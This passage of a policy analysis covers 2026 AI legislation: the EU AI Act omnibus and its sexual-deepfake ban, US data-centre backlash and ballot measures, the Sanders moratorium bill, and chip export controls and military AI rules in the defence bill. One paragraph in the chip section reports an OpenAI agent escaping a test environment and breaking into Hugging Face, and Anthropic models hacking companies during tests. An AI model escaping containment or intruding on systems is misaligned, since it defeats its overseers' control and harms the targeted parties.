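In Kingdon's terms, Grok was the focusing event and the omnibus was the open window. The window was unusually valuable because Parliament and the Council cannot propose laws themselves but can amend the Commission's proposals. Without the omnibus, they would have had to ask the Commission for a separate proposal and negotiate it from the start. EU laws took an average of about 20 months to pass in the last parliamentary term, while the omnibus took a little over seven.

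The ban is therefore a fairly strong case of riding along. It would probably have become law eventually, because governments and Parliament both supported it, and the US Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act as a standalone law. Other EU laws and national criminal law also covered part of the problem. The bundle probably mainly brought the ban forward by a year or more.

The ban may also have required concessions. Caroli writes that the left in Parliament used its political capital on the ban and gave way to the right on industry's demands, expecting the Council and the Commission to block the wider exemption. That expectation nearly proved wrong. The left may also have conceded more than it needed to, since the Council had adopted its own version of the ban before Parliament's committees voted.

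### An industry group's objection to the bundle

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the delay, but not in the same bill as the other changes. In its February position paper, *AI omnibus* (2026), it asked legislators to request a separate proposal to postpone the high-risk rules, so that they could pass the delay quickly and spend longer on deeper reform. It complained that an "adopt now or lose the delay" dynamic was pushing legislators to accept a weak package before August.

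In February 2025 the Commission proposed delaying rules on companies' sustainability reporting, and Parliament approved the delay on April 3. The trade associations cited this precedent in their joint statement of March 2026.

DIGITALEUROPE's reason was that it wanted to change the AI Act more than the deadline allowed. It wanted the Act to stop applying directly to all regulated product sectors, and it wanted to abolish registration for systems that companies judged not to be high-risk. If its reasoning was right, bundling protected the Act's safety rules. Supporters of the wider exemption could not insist on everything they wanted, because without an agreement the companies they wanted to help would have had to meet the original deadline.

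The outcome largely supports this. Parliament asked for twelve sectors and got one, and the law firm Linklaters judged that negotiators had watered down even the Commission's modest simplifications. But the deadline put pressure on both sides, and the Council conceded on machinery in the final week. Caroli expects the separate data protection proposal to move more slowly and potentially be more disruptive, partly because it has no such deadline. Without a deadline, reform of the AI Act could also have been slower and more disruptive, though a long negotiation also gives opponents more time to organise.

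### Whether unfinished standards explain the delay

The official reason for the delay was practical. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards describe how to meet them. If a company follows an approved standard, regulators presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Companies may use other methods, but small firms would struggle to devise and defend their own.

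The standards were clearly late. DIGITALEUROPE, citing the committee writing them, expected only a few by mid-2026 and several not until late 2026 or 2027. Many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents unions and other civil society groups as well as employers, also supported linking the delay to the standards. Caroli, who criticizes industry's other demands, writes that the original date was widely considered unworkable.

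The exact length of the delay is harder to justify in this way. Before the deal, the standards committee had suggested that the full set of standards might not be ready until December 2026, according to a law firm's note that longform.social cites. The calculation below assumes that the standards arrived then and that the Commission confirmed them at once.

| Rules | Start under the Commission's proposal | Start under the adopted text | Difference |
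|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | June 2027 | December 2027 | 6 months |
| AI in regulated products | December 2027 | August 2028 | 8 months |

Legislators preferred fixed dates because companies could plan for them. Further delays to the standards would shrink these differences. DIGITALEUROPE says that companies need at least twelve months after the formal publication of a standard, which would make December 2027 about right for the listed uses. So perhaps half a year of the delay is debatable, and the rest follows fairly directly from the missing standards.

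Duties under the AI Act can start without formal standards, as those for general-purpose models did in August 2025 with only a code of practice. But few companies train such models, and those that do can afford specialist lawyers. The high-risk rules cover many small firms in very different industries, and a single code for all of them would have been much harder to write.

The competitiveness campaign led the EU to take machinery out of the Act's main regime permanently, while toys and medical devices stayed in, and to relax the duty on staff training, which already applied. Missing standards do not explain these changes or the rest of the package. Without the campaign, the EU would probably still have postponed the high-risk rules, perhaps in a short separate law like the one on sustainability reporting. AI in machinery would then have stayed under the AI Act, and the ban on sexual images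 would have had to wait for another bill.

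## Data centres, energy and the conditions attached to building them

While European manufacturers argued over how the AI Act should treat machinery, AI companies in the United States were struggling to get permission for data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Neighbours objected because of electricity bills, water and pollution, and by the autumn of 2026 politicians of both parties were promising restrictions. AI safety advocates might gain allies and some leverage from this anger, because developers need data centres and many people now want to set conditions on them. But once politicians have acted on electricity bills, they might feel they have done enough about AI.

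### How AI became an energy issue

A large AI data centre uses as much power as a city. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage planned a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that would need about 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia. Towns that restrict data centres often set the limit at 25 megawatts, and this campus would use about 140 times that.

A data centre project depends on local, state and federal officials. The town or county controls land use and may offer tax breaks. State regulators decide which customers pay for new power lines and plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the regional operators that connect large users to the grid, and in June 2026 it ordered them to propose changes to that process. None of these officials normally has authority over the AI models inside the data centre.

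Electricity bills became the main grievance because a utility usually recovers the cost of a new power line through its rates. Unless regulators assign that cost to the data centre, households pay part of it. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) quotes an organiser who canvassed in northern Florida and said people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, denies that data centres are to blame for higher prices. Residents also complain about noise, water use and air pollution.

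### The coalition for building

Technology companies want quick permits, more electricity and early connections to the grid. In an April 2026 paper on industrial policy, OpenAI called for faster grid development, a public wealth fund and new social programmes, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Utilities earn a return on the lines and plants they build, so they gain from large new customers. Construction unions want the building jobs.

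Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves launched the AI Infrastructure Coalition in November 2025. Quartz describes its message as mainly about the jobs AI could create. Sinema had already spoken in favour of a proposed data centre in Chandler, Arizona, where residents were worried about bills and water. The city council unanimously rejected the proposal in December.

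Senator Thom Tillis told Quartz that the industry was "sort of operating as one". That is probably truer of energy than of safety rules. Every developer needs electricity, but OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing safety bills in Illinois.

The industry's supporters in Congress offered a concession on costs, the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would make states consider requiring data centres to pay in full for the new power plants and lines they need, though states could reject that standard. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) report in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* that Google and Microsoft endorsed the bill and the Data Center Coalition supported its approach. A House subcommittee approved it in June, along with a bill on forecasting electricity demand and another on technology for improving the grid. As Siegel and Portuondo describe them, all three bills deal with electricity and none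 with testing or releasing AI models. Anthropic's lobbying report for that quarter lists energy infrastructure and AI standards as separate entries.

The bill suits large developers because the concession costs them relatively little. A company that pays for its own power line may get its data centre sooner, and it remains free to release whatever model it trains there.

### The coalition against

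The opponents have even less in common than the supporters. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food and Water Watch urged the House to vote against the Ratepayer Protection Act. Black environmental groups in Memphis had earlier challenged pollution from a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) lists politicians who joined the opposition as the election approached. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", now wanted to restrict data centres in rural areas and end tax incentives. In Wisconsin, a Republican ally of Trump and a democratic socialist both campaigned against data centres.

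Public opinion explains the change. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 people in late August, 65 percent said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats. McDowell News' *Data center politics* cites a Gallup survey that found about 71 percent opposed.

These surveys were about data centres. Quartz cites a 2025 Pew poll on a separate question, in which more than half of Americans considered AI a major threat to society. If the Gallup and Pew figures hold for the same population, at least a fifth of Americans must hold both views, since 71 and 50 add up to 121 percent. The true overlap could be two or three times that. But someone who fears AI and dislikes a nearby data centre may still have no opinion about testing models before release.

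### The ballot measures of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data-centre construction in different ways, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports more exactly that a yes vote would have limited data centres in 28 cases and allowed or supported them in the other 13. The side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

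The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra review requirements for industrial projects, including data centres.

Montminy sorts all 50 data-centre measures of 2026, including those with votes before or after November, into four groups:

| Type of measure | Number in 2026 | Example from November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and temporary pauses | 24 | Defiance, Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts |
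| Advisory questions | 10 | Bloomington, Illinois, asked voters whether to pause data centres |
| Decisions on one project | 9 | Voters decided on rezoning, bonds or a development agreement for a named site |
| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Janesville, Wisconsin, will need voters' approval for projects above $450 million on a former General Motors site |

Every group concerns land, construction or public money. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker, uses a similar list of categories, none of which covers what a company trains in a data centre or how it tests the result. A town would struggle to enforce a rule on training or testing, because a developer can train a model in one state, store it in another and sell access to it everywhere.

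The results overstate national opposition somewhat. In a September count of 38 measures, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition, so most votes took place where opponents were already organised. Some of the measures are also only advisory and cannot ban construction or halt planned facilities, although Mahoney wrote that voters outside Harwood had done one or the other.

State proposals had a similar focus. Maine's legislature voted to pause data-centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. According to MultiState, she conceded that a pause would be "appropriate" given the effects of large data centres on the environment and electricity rates in other states. In Ohio, supporters of a constitutional amendment setting a 25-megawatt limit did not collect enough signatures for the 2026 ballot.

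### The federal moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. It would also stop projects already under construction.

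AI safety review is the first condition:

| What the later laws must ensure | What they would regulate |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" | AI models and products |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Jobs |
| The public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate | Profits |
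| New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills | Buildings |
| They do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Buildings |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Buildings |
| They receive no government subsidy | Buildings |
| They create union jobs with strong labour standards | Buildings |

One of the later laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

The first condition is stricter than anything in California's two frontier bills, neither of which would have required the government to approve a model. It also applies to "artificial intelligence products" in general, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. The bill does not specify which agency would review them or what tests it would use, so the later law would have to settle these questions.

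Sanders's bill is mainly about AI itself. Its findings list ten warnings by or about prominent people. Most concern job losses or catastrophe, and only one, about Mark Zuckerberg's planned data centre in Louisiana, concerns electricity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the aim as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

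A moratorium on new data centres could give safety advocates some leverage. Developers who oppose mandatory testing currently benefit from deadlock in Congress, but under a moratorium they would need a new law, and safety advocates could refuse to end the moratorium without a review law. However, one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium and ignore its conditions. A coalition large enough to pass the moratorium over a president's veto could also probably pass a safety review directly, unless many of its members cared only about the data centres themselves and might settle for lower electricity bills instead of a review.

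The bill has made little progress. Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had led the attempt to freeze state AI laws. At the end of August it was still in committee and Sanders was its only sponsor, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24. LegiScan's entry for that version (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats, among them Rashida Tlaib, Jim McGovern and Maxine Waters. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, and neither had acted by the end of August.

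The House sponsors and Sanders emphasised different dangers. Sanders's summary of the first condition mentions the future of humanity, while *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability". The House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the original wording, and Ocasio-Cortez did speak of the "existential harm AI poses to our society". But one cosponsor, Terri Sewell of Alabama, said she supported the bill to protect workers, communities, natural resources and consumers (Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, independently called for a national moratorium on the day of the House introduction, citing energy demand and the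 environment.

The extra conditions may also keep out Republicans who dislike data centres. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied how members of 33 national parliaments talked about AI and work. Of the responses they proposed, 55 percent were investment or support for adoption, and 22 percent were regulation or restriction. Radical-left parties were the clearest supporters of restriction, while the radical right mostly sided with business-friendly parties. The speeches were not about energy or model safety, but they suggest that a Republican who wants to stop a data centre in his district might not support a bill that also redistributes AI companies' wealth.

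Chip makers have their own reason to oppose the bill. It would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, and hardly any country has laws that would meet the whole list.

### What Congress did with the anger

The bill on electricity costs, the Ratepayer Protection Act, was the one that advanced, passing the House on September 16 by 417 votes to 3. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) noted that its lead sponsors, the Republican Gabe Evans and the Democrat Kathy Castor, were both in competitive races. *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) reports that Republicans in close races had pressed their leaders to schedule it. The committee chairman, Brett Guthrie, argued that the bill fitted the White House's aims at a time when Trump was attacking AI regulation.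 It let members respond to voters' anger over data centres without regulating AI.

The Ratepayer Protection Act would not have changed much. A former FERC commissioner told Roll Call that its direct effect would be limited, and the consultancy ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026). Even so, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the data-centre industry had objected to late changes in committee.

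On September 30, Senate Democrats blocked the House-passed data centre bill. *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center energy* (Boudreaux, 2026) reports that the vote was 57 to 43, three short of the sixty needed, with four Democrats in favour. Democrats had an opportunity to bargain because Republicans wanted the bill before the election and could not pass it alone. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that Democrats objected that the bill did not go far enough. Martin Heinrich, their leader on energy policy, wanted data centres to pay their full share of grid costs, which his own bill would have required. His published objections did not include a demand for model testing.

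Josh Hawley is an even clearer example. He proposed licences for AI developers in 2023, which makes him the kind of ally safety advocates would hope to find among critics of data centres. In June 2026 he told Siegel and Portuondo that "there shouldn't be any more data center development" until Congress passed the Ratepayer Protection Act. He wanted to use construction as leverage for lower electricity costs rather than for AI safety measures.

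This is evidence that the energy dispute draws attention to electricity bills and land, but weaker evidence that it crowds out AI safety measures. The House passed the cost bill under a procedure for quick votes, so it used little floor time, and neither Roll Call nor Portuondo and Davidson mention a safety bill that was displaced. Hawley's licensing proposal had also stalled before the backlash.

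### Whether the opponents could become allies

The best argument for an alliance is that opposition to data centres may change how legislators see AI as a whole. Opponents of nuclear power changed that industry's image in this way. If voters come to see AI as imposing costs on them, legislators may be more willing to regulate it in other ways. Portuondo and Davidson wrote that public concern about both the costs and the safety of AI had reached a "fever pitch", and that the House vote could lead to further action on AI.

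The comparison with nuclear power is weak because people near a proposed reactor feared an accident at that reactor, so stopping it removed the danger. Stopping a data centre spares residents the noise and the effect on local bills, but the developer can train the same model elsewhere. A national moratorium would slow developers down more, and Sanders wants it partly for that reason. But developers could still train and release models on the computers they already have, without any new test.

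The conditions on data centres are also easy to separate from rules on AI models. Developers could satisfy most local opponents by paying for power lines, using less water and building elsewhere, and more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others have already signed a voluntary White House pledge on electricity costs. Trump's December 2025 order separated the two further by proposing a law that would override state AI laws but leave states their rules on data-centre infrastructure. A town could still refuse a data centre under such a law, but its state might lose the power to make developers report accidents with their models.

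## Chip export controls in the annual US defence bill

By early December 2026, three bills limiting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them were close to becoming law as additions to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Congress had dropped a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill at the last stage.

### Why members add to the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy and authorises spending. The act for fiscal 2026 was the 65th in 65 years, according to Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. A member who gets a provision into the final text can therefore be fairly sure it will become law. The act can also cover almost any subject. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) put its length at more than 3,000 pages.

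The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes its own version of the bill. In the Senate, many additions arrive in a manager's amendment, a package the bill's leaders assemble for senators to accept in one vote. Leaders of the two committees then negotiate a single text. In 2025 they published it on December 7, a few days late because they were still bargaining over key provisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). The House passed it within days by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate passed it on December 17 by 77 to 20. Congress had enacted the 2020 law's AI risk framework in the same kind of package.

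Non-military provisions in the defence bill normally need the consent of the chairs of the committees that handle those subjects. For export controls, these are the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. One reluctant chair can therefore keep a chip measure out of the bill even if most members support it.

### Whether a chip control is a safety measure

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can design or make. A government that decides who may buy the chips has some control over who can train the most powerful models, including foreign developers whom its testing and reporting rules cannot cover. The same control is an industrial measure if it is meant to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones and leave more chips for American buyers. A rule can serve both safety and industrial aims, so its wording is the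 best guide to what its drafters cared about.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as introduced in April 2026, lists four things the Commerce Department must certify before it approves a sale to China:

- The buyer will not help China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations.
- The sale will not harm the US defence industry or make chips scarcer for Americans.
- It will not reduce the US lead in total installed computing power.
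- It will not harm national security in general.

The condition on military and surveillance use counts as a safety measure, while those on supply and computing power are industrial measures. None of the four conditions addresses whether the buyer tests its models or could lose control of them.

One objection to export controls is that they do nothing about unsafe models built in the United States. In July 2026, the month the three bills entered the Senate's package, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both developers are American, so a limit on sales to China would not have restricted their access to chips.

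Supporters can fairly answer that no law has to solve every problem, and that domestic rules cannot slow Chinese developers. They can also argue that a larger lead would let American companies spend more time on safety. But companies could just as well use that time to build stronger models, and the chip bills do not require them to spend it on safety. The safety case for chip controls therefore depends heavily on other laws.

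### The GAIN AI Act and the fiscal 2026 bill

In September 2025 the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defence bill. It would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries (Congressional Record, 2025).

A chip company that had agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese cloud provider, for example, would have had to announce the price and quantity, wait at least 15 business days, and give preference to any American buyer that wanted some of the chips on the same terms. To get an export licence, it would also have had to certify that no American orders were waiting, that the sale would not create a backlog, and that foreign customers were not getting a better deal. The Commerce Department would have had to reject any application without this certificate.

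The drafters wrote that demand far exceeded supply and that American buyers were waiting months for chips. During such a shortage, hardly any seller could have truthfully certified that it had no backlog, so the rule would have been almost a ban. Once the shortage ended, the rule would have stopped blocking sales, however powerful the chips were. The amendment also urged the department to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, but that passage was not binding. GAIN was therefore mainly an industrial measure, which gave all American buyers the same priority regardless of what they planned to train.

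Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported that Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the requirement to the defence bill. The Senate passed a version of the bill that included it. According to Lawfare, negotiators dropped it from the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

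AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a list by an association of research universities, shows that the negotiators included new national security limits on American investment abroad, so they did not reject all measures aimed at foreign rivals. The White House did not get everything it wanted either, because the negotiators also left out preemption of state AI laws.

Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN. Nvidia did lobby against it, but the $5 million figure is probably too high, because the company reported spending about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

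### The three bills of 2026

On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the defence bill, which did not include GAIN. The next day Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. The administration had just moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

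Mast's bill treated AI chips much like weapons. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish security think tank, explained that the Commerce Department would send Congress each proposed licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. Because a president can veto such a resolution, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the administration wanted. The publicity and the 30-day delay might restrain the administration more than Congress's power to block sales would.

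Under the Senate version, chips such as the H200 need a licence and notice to Congress, while stronger ones cannot be sold to Chinese buyers. The main threshold is a score of 21,000 for "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 16,000 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips about 36,000. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the threshold is 4,800, which stops a company from designing a new chip to fall just below the higher threshold.

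The three bills cover different stages of the supply chain. The middle column below is mostly based on *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the bills as they stood on December 4.

| Bill | What it would do | How sponsors softened it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block sales of lesser chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres | The ban had been two years |
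| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling | An early version insisted on location checks within six months |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match US controls on chip-making machines, after which US controls would apply to their companies | Companies would need permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier text banned it |

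The Chip Security Act shows how far sponsors went to meet industry's complaints. After an early version described by Senator Tom Cotton's office, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a newer one in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would give the department up to a year and accept on-site inventories instead of electronic tracking. The department could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much and certain other conditions were met. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a switch that could disable a chip remotely, and that it does not apply to chips inside the United States.

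### From July to December 2026

The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, the three chip bills went into the manager's amendment, according to a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted as *Tech* (2026). On July 14, the day the news broke, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

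The chip bills therefore had the leaders' agreement, but no bill that could carry them was moving through Congress. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, could still compare the House's bill only with a text that had cleared the Senate committee. Roll Call reported that Senate Democrats demanded votes on the chip bills during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit in September, although the defence bill was stuck until after the elections.

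On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Negotiators had not published the final text as of December 4 but expected to release it within days. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and Trump had to sign it.

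The most likely reason these bills got further than GAIN is that they conflicted less with the president's position. Senator Jim Banks's office presented the ban in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) as writing Trump's policy into law, since the administration already prohibited Blackwell sales to China. It also claimed that the administration's January rule on H200 sales had adopted GAIN's core principles.

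Nvidia also had less to lose. It had stopped selling licensed H200s in China and told investors to expect no revenue there, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the previous quarter. Three days before Scott's endorsement, it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its tracking software. The announcement may have made the Chip Security Act look less threatening or less necessary.

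If Congress passes the sales ban, it may change little at first, but it would prevent a president from reversing the policy alone for a year and a half. The decision to allow H200 sales shows why members might want that protection. The tracking rules and the controls on foreign machines would change more, because they add new requirements.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters include China hawks in both parties. FDD Action lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the AI Overwatch Act's original Senate sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0. Warren argued that selling advanced chips to China was "bad in the short run and worse in the long run", according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

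AI safety groups joined them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the freeze on state AI laws, endorsed all three bills. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that American leadership was at risk if China could get the best chips (Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). The group's statement covers smuggling and China's military but not accidents, testing or loss of control. The group may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade Republicans, but a senator convinced by it would have no new reason to support testing American models.

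Anthropic was the main exception among AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in February and then met Warren privately. Warren said they discussed AI safety and keeping chips in the United States, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Amodei has supported limits on China's access to chips and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the chip limits, because it needs chips and competes with Chinese developers.

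Most of the industry opposed the bills. In a letter of September 3, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, though they may not all have wanted the letter. The groups' best argument is that foreign customers will not trust chips they believe Washington can monitor. Those customers may then buy from someone else, and the United States would lose both the sale and its influence over how they use AI.

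Opponents can make a similar case about China, where a ban gives local chip makers a guaranteed market. The April text of the AI Overwatch Act orders a study of whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, but it bans the strongest chips without waiting for the results.

The other objections come from abroad and from people who want a defence bill without additions. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chip-making machines and expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the defence bill.

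Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, warned that adding chip rules to the defence bill would harm the chip industry. The stronger case for a "clean" bill is that a member who opposes only the chip rules cannot reject them in the final vote without voting against the whole bill. The same argument would apply to an AI safety duty that Congress added to the bill.

### Rules for the military's own AI

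The defence bill also contains more ordinary safety measures, but they apply to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. People would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selects targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and a central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

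The text largely follows a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. Republicans accepted the text into the committee's draft, which they could do easily because it does not oppose autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the same draft creates a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

The committee left out some stricter measures. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, and other Democrats wanted more specific protection against domestic surveillance. The testing requirement may lack money, since the administration had proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

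The House version directs the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and creates a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers. Both versions include some form of incident reporting, so that measure has a fairly good chance of staying in the bill after negotiations.

### The antitrust exemption

One measure in the Senate's negotiations did concern commercial developers. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, so a company's lawyers may advise it against discussing a dangerous flaw with its rivals.

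If a developer discovered a way to make its model give detailed help with a biological weapon, and suspected that the same method worked on other companies' models, an antitrust exemption would let it warn those companies with less legal risk. In July, Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Members of both parties introduced the House version.

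This is a real safety measure, but an unusually easy one for companies to accept because it removes a restriction on them and does not compel anyone to share anything. If the exemption covers only information about risks, it may not protect an agreement among developers to delay their models together, which is closer to the conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent.

In early December, it was unclear what would happen to the exemption. Faisal covers the three chip bills in his account of the final negotiations but does not mention the exemption. Nobody outside the negotiations could check whether it was included until the text came out, and the separate bill remained another possible route.

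### What stayed outside the bill

By the summer of 2026, members had also proposed testing duties, incident reporting and shutdown requirements for commercial models, but in separate bills. Roll Call, Faisal, and Lau and colleagues report no attempt to add any of these requirements to the defence bill, though members file so many amendments that someone may have tried.

| Measure | The Pentagon's own AI | Chips sold abroad | Commercial models in the United States |
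|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | In the Senate committee's text | None for the models trained on them | Separate bill from Senator Mark Warner |
| Incident reporting | In both versions | Huizenga's text allows a duty to report chips that sellers cannot account for | Voluntary, in Warner's bill |
| Ability to shut the system down | In the Senate committee's text | Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require it | Separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act |

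The industrial-policy coalition seems to select among safety measures more than it helps them all into the defence bill. Members were willing to write testing, reporting and shutdown rules for the Pentagon, and to burden Nvidia to counter China, but they did not use the bill to put comparable duties on American model developers. The chip bills have some safety value, but mainly because limiting Chinese developers' access to chips happened to serve safety as well as the sponsors' aim of beating China. The antitrust exemption, if it survives, would fit the same pattern because the companies it covers would gain from it.

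The military rules come closer to being a safety measure that advances as part of a larger bill, since a Democratic safety text was included in a Republican committee's draft and moved forward within days. But Congress advances the defence bill for military reasons, so the rules are weak evidence of which safety measures an industrial-policy coalition will support.

It is much harder to show that the chip bills crowded out a commercial duty. Warner introduced his bill on July 21, and sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. By then the Senate committee had finished its text and the manager's amendment already included the chip bills. Negotiators could still have added a commercial duty in the following months. A 3,000-page bill has room for both, so the chip bills did not take its place.

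The need for committee consent is a more convincing obstacle. Banks had been pushing for chip controls since at least September 2025 and still needed Scott's approval in December 2026. A sponsor who wanted to add a testing requirement for commercial models would probably have needed approval from Ted Cruz, the Senate Commerce Committee chairman, who had spent the previous summer trying to stop states from enforcing their own.

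## The US frontier AI bills of 2026: one package, then separate bills

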